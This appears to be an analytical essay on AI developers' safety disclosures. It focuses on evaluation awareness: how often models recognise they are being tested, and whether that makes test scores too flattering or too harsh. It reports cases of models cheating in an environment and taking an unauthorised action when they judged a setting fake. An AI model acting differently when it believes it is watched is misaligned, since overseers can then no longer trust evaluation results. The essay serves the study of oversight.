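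The most important new figure concerns evaluation awareness. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activations examined audit transcripts, and a judge scored each from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the activations linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice. As cheema reports, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached that score, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, had already listed as a limitation that such awareness might be more common than the company believed.

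cheema finds the card's wording confusing and its results incomplete, which makes it unclear how common the awareness is. The more serious criticism is that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The 43% doesn't provide one, because a model could reach a high score by behaving better or worse. The analysis of Mythos 5.1's activations found examples of both good and bad conduct under awareness. Sometimes the model represented the situation as a test, never said so and behaved well. At other times it represented the environment as fake and took an unauthorised action.

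Outside experiments don't settle whether test scores make models look better or worse than they are in real use. Telling Fable 5.2 about a test sharply reduced its cheating in peralice's single environment, which suggests that test scores can be too flattering. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found the opposite pattern at OpenAI. All six models in the study succeeded less often in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true purpose shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it a false purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose also had the largest gaps between testing and real use.

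Suppose awareness influences S in 172 (43%) of the 400 scenarios in T's suite, and S fails one of these and seven of the other 228, for an overall failure rate of 2%. If S without the awareness would have failed the 172 at the same rate as the other 228, we would expect about 12 failures in total, or 3.1%. If S instead failed some scenarios because it thought they were harmless tests, 2% would be too high. To find out whether 2% is too low or too high, the developer would have to rerun the 172 scenarios with S's awareness increased or suppressed.

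### Disclosure at OpenAI

OpenAI describes one part of training more specifically than Anthropic's card does, naming some of the models that supplied GPT-6 Astra's synthetic data. It also identified the grader in its study of simulated deployments. OpenAI organises its general account of alignment testing by method, which helps readers see what each method can reveal but doesn't show who wrote and judged each test.

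Like Anthropic, OpenAI has learned about gaps in its tests from real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use, a model for long tasks failed in ways that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new evaluations.

Either company could make its tests easier to assess by publishing a table for each suite that lists who or what wrote the items, simulated the users and acted as judge, and how each relates to the models used in training. Anthropic's card already contains several of these entries, but they are far apart, with the training data described on page 11 and the judge named on page 106.
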